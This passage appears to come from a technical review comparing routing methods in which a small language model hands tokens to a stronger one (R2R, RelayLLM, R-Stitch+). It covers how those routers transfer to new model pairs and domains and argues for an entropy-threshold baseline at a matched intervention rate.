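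R2R's router takes its small model's activations and token embeddings as input, and its labels depend on where the two models differ, so a new pair needs new labels and a new router. The intervention rate may also change. When *TokenRouter* ran R2R's official router for a Qwen3 pair with 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, the strong model wrote about 35 percent of tokens, nearly three times the share in the original AIME tests. By the earlier calculation, that would take 57 percent of the strong model's time instead of 34 percent.

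RelayLLM is easier to connect to another strong model because the small model only has to write a command. But accuracy was highest with the 8-billion-parameter strong model used in training and slightly lower with a 14-billion-parameter one. The small model had apparently adapted to the style of the 8-billion-parameter model's text.

Routers seem to transfer more easily to new subjects. Chen and colleagues trained R-Stitch+ only on mathematics, and its scores on three tests of science, logic and general knowledge were within 1.6 points of the entropy threshold's. On CRUXEval, which tests reasoning about code, it scored 69.9 percent against 87.3 for the entropy threshold. The latter score may be a reporting error, because it is 17 points above the strong model's own score.

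An entropy trigger needs only a new threshold when the pair of models changes, so it is the natural baseline for a trained router. A fair comparison sets both to the same intervention rate and the same measured time per answer.
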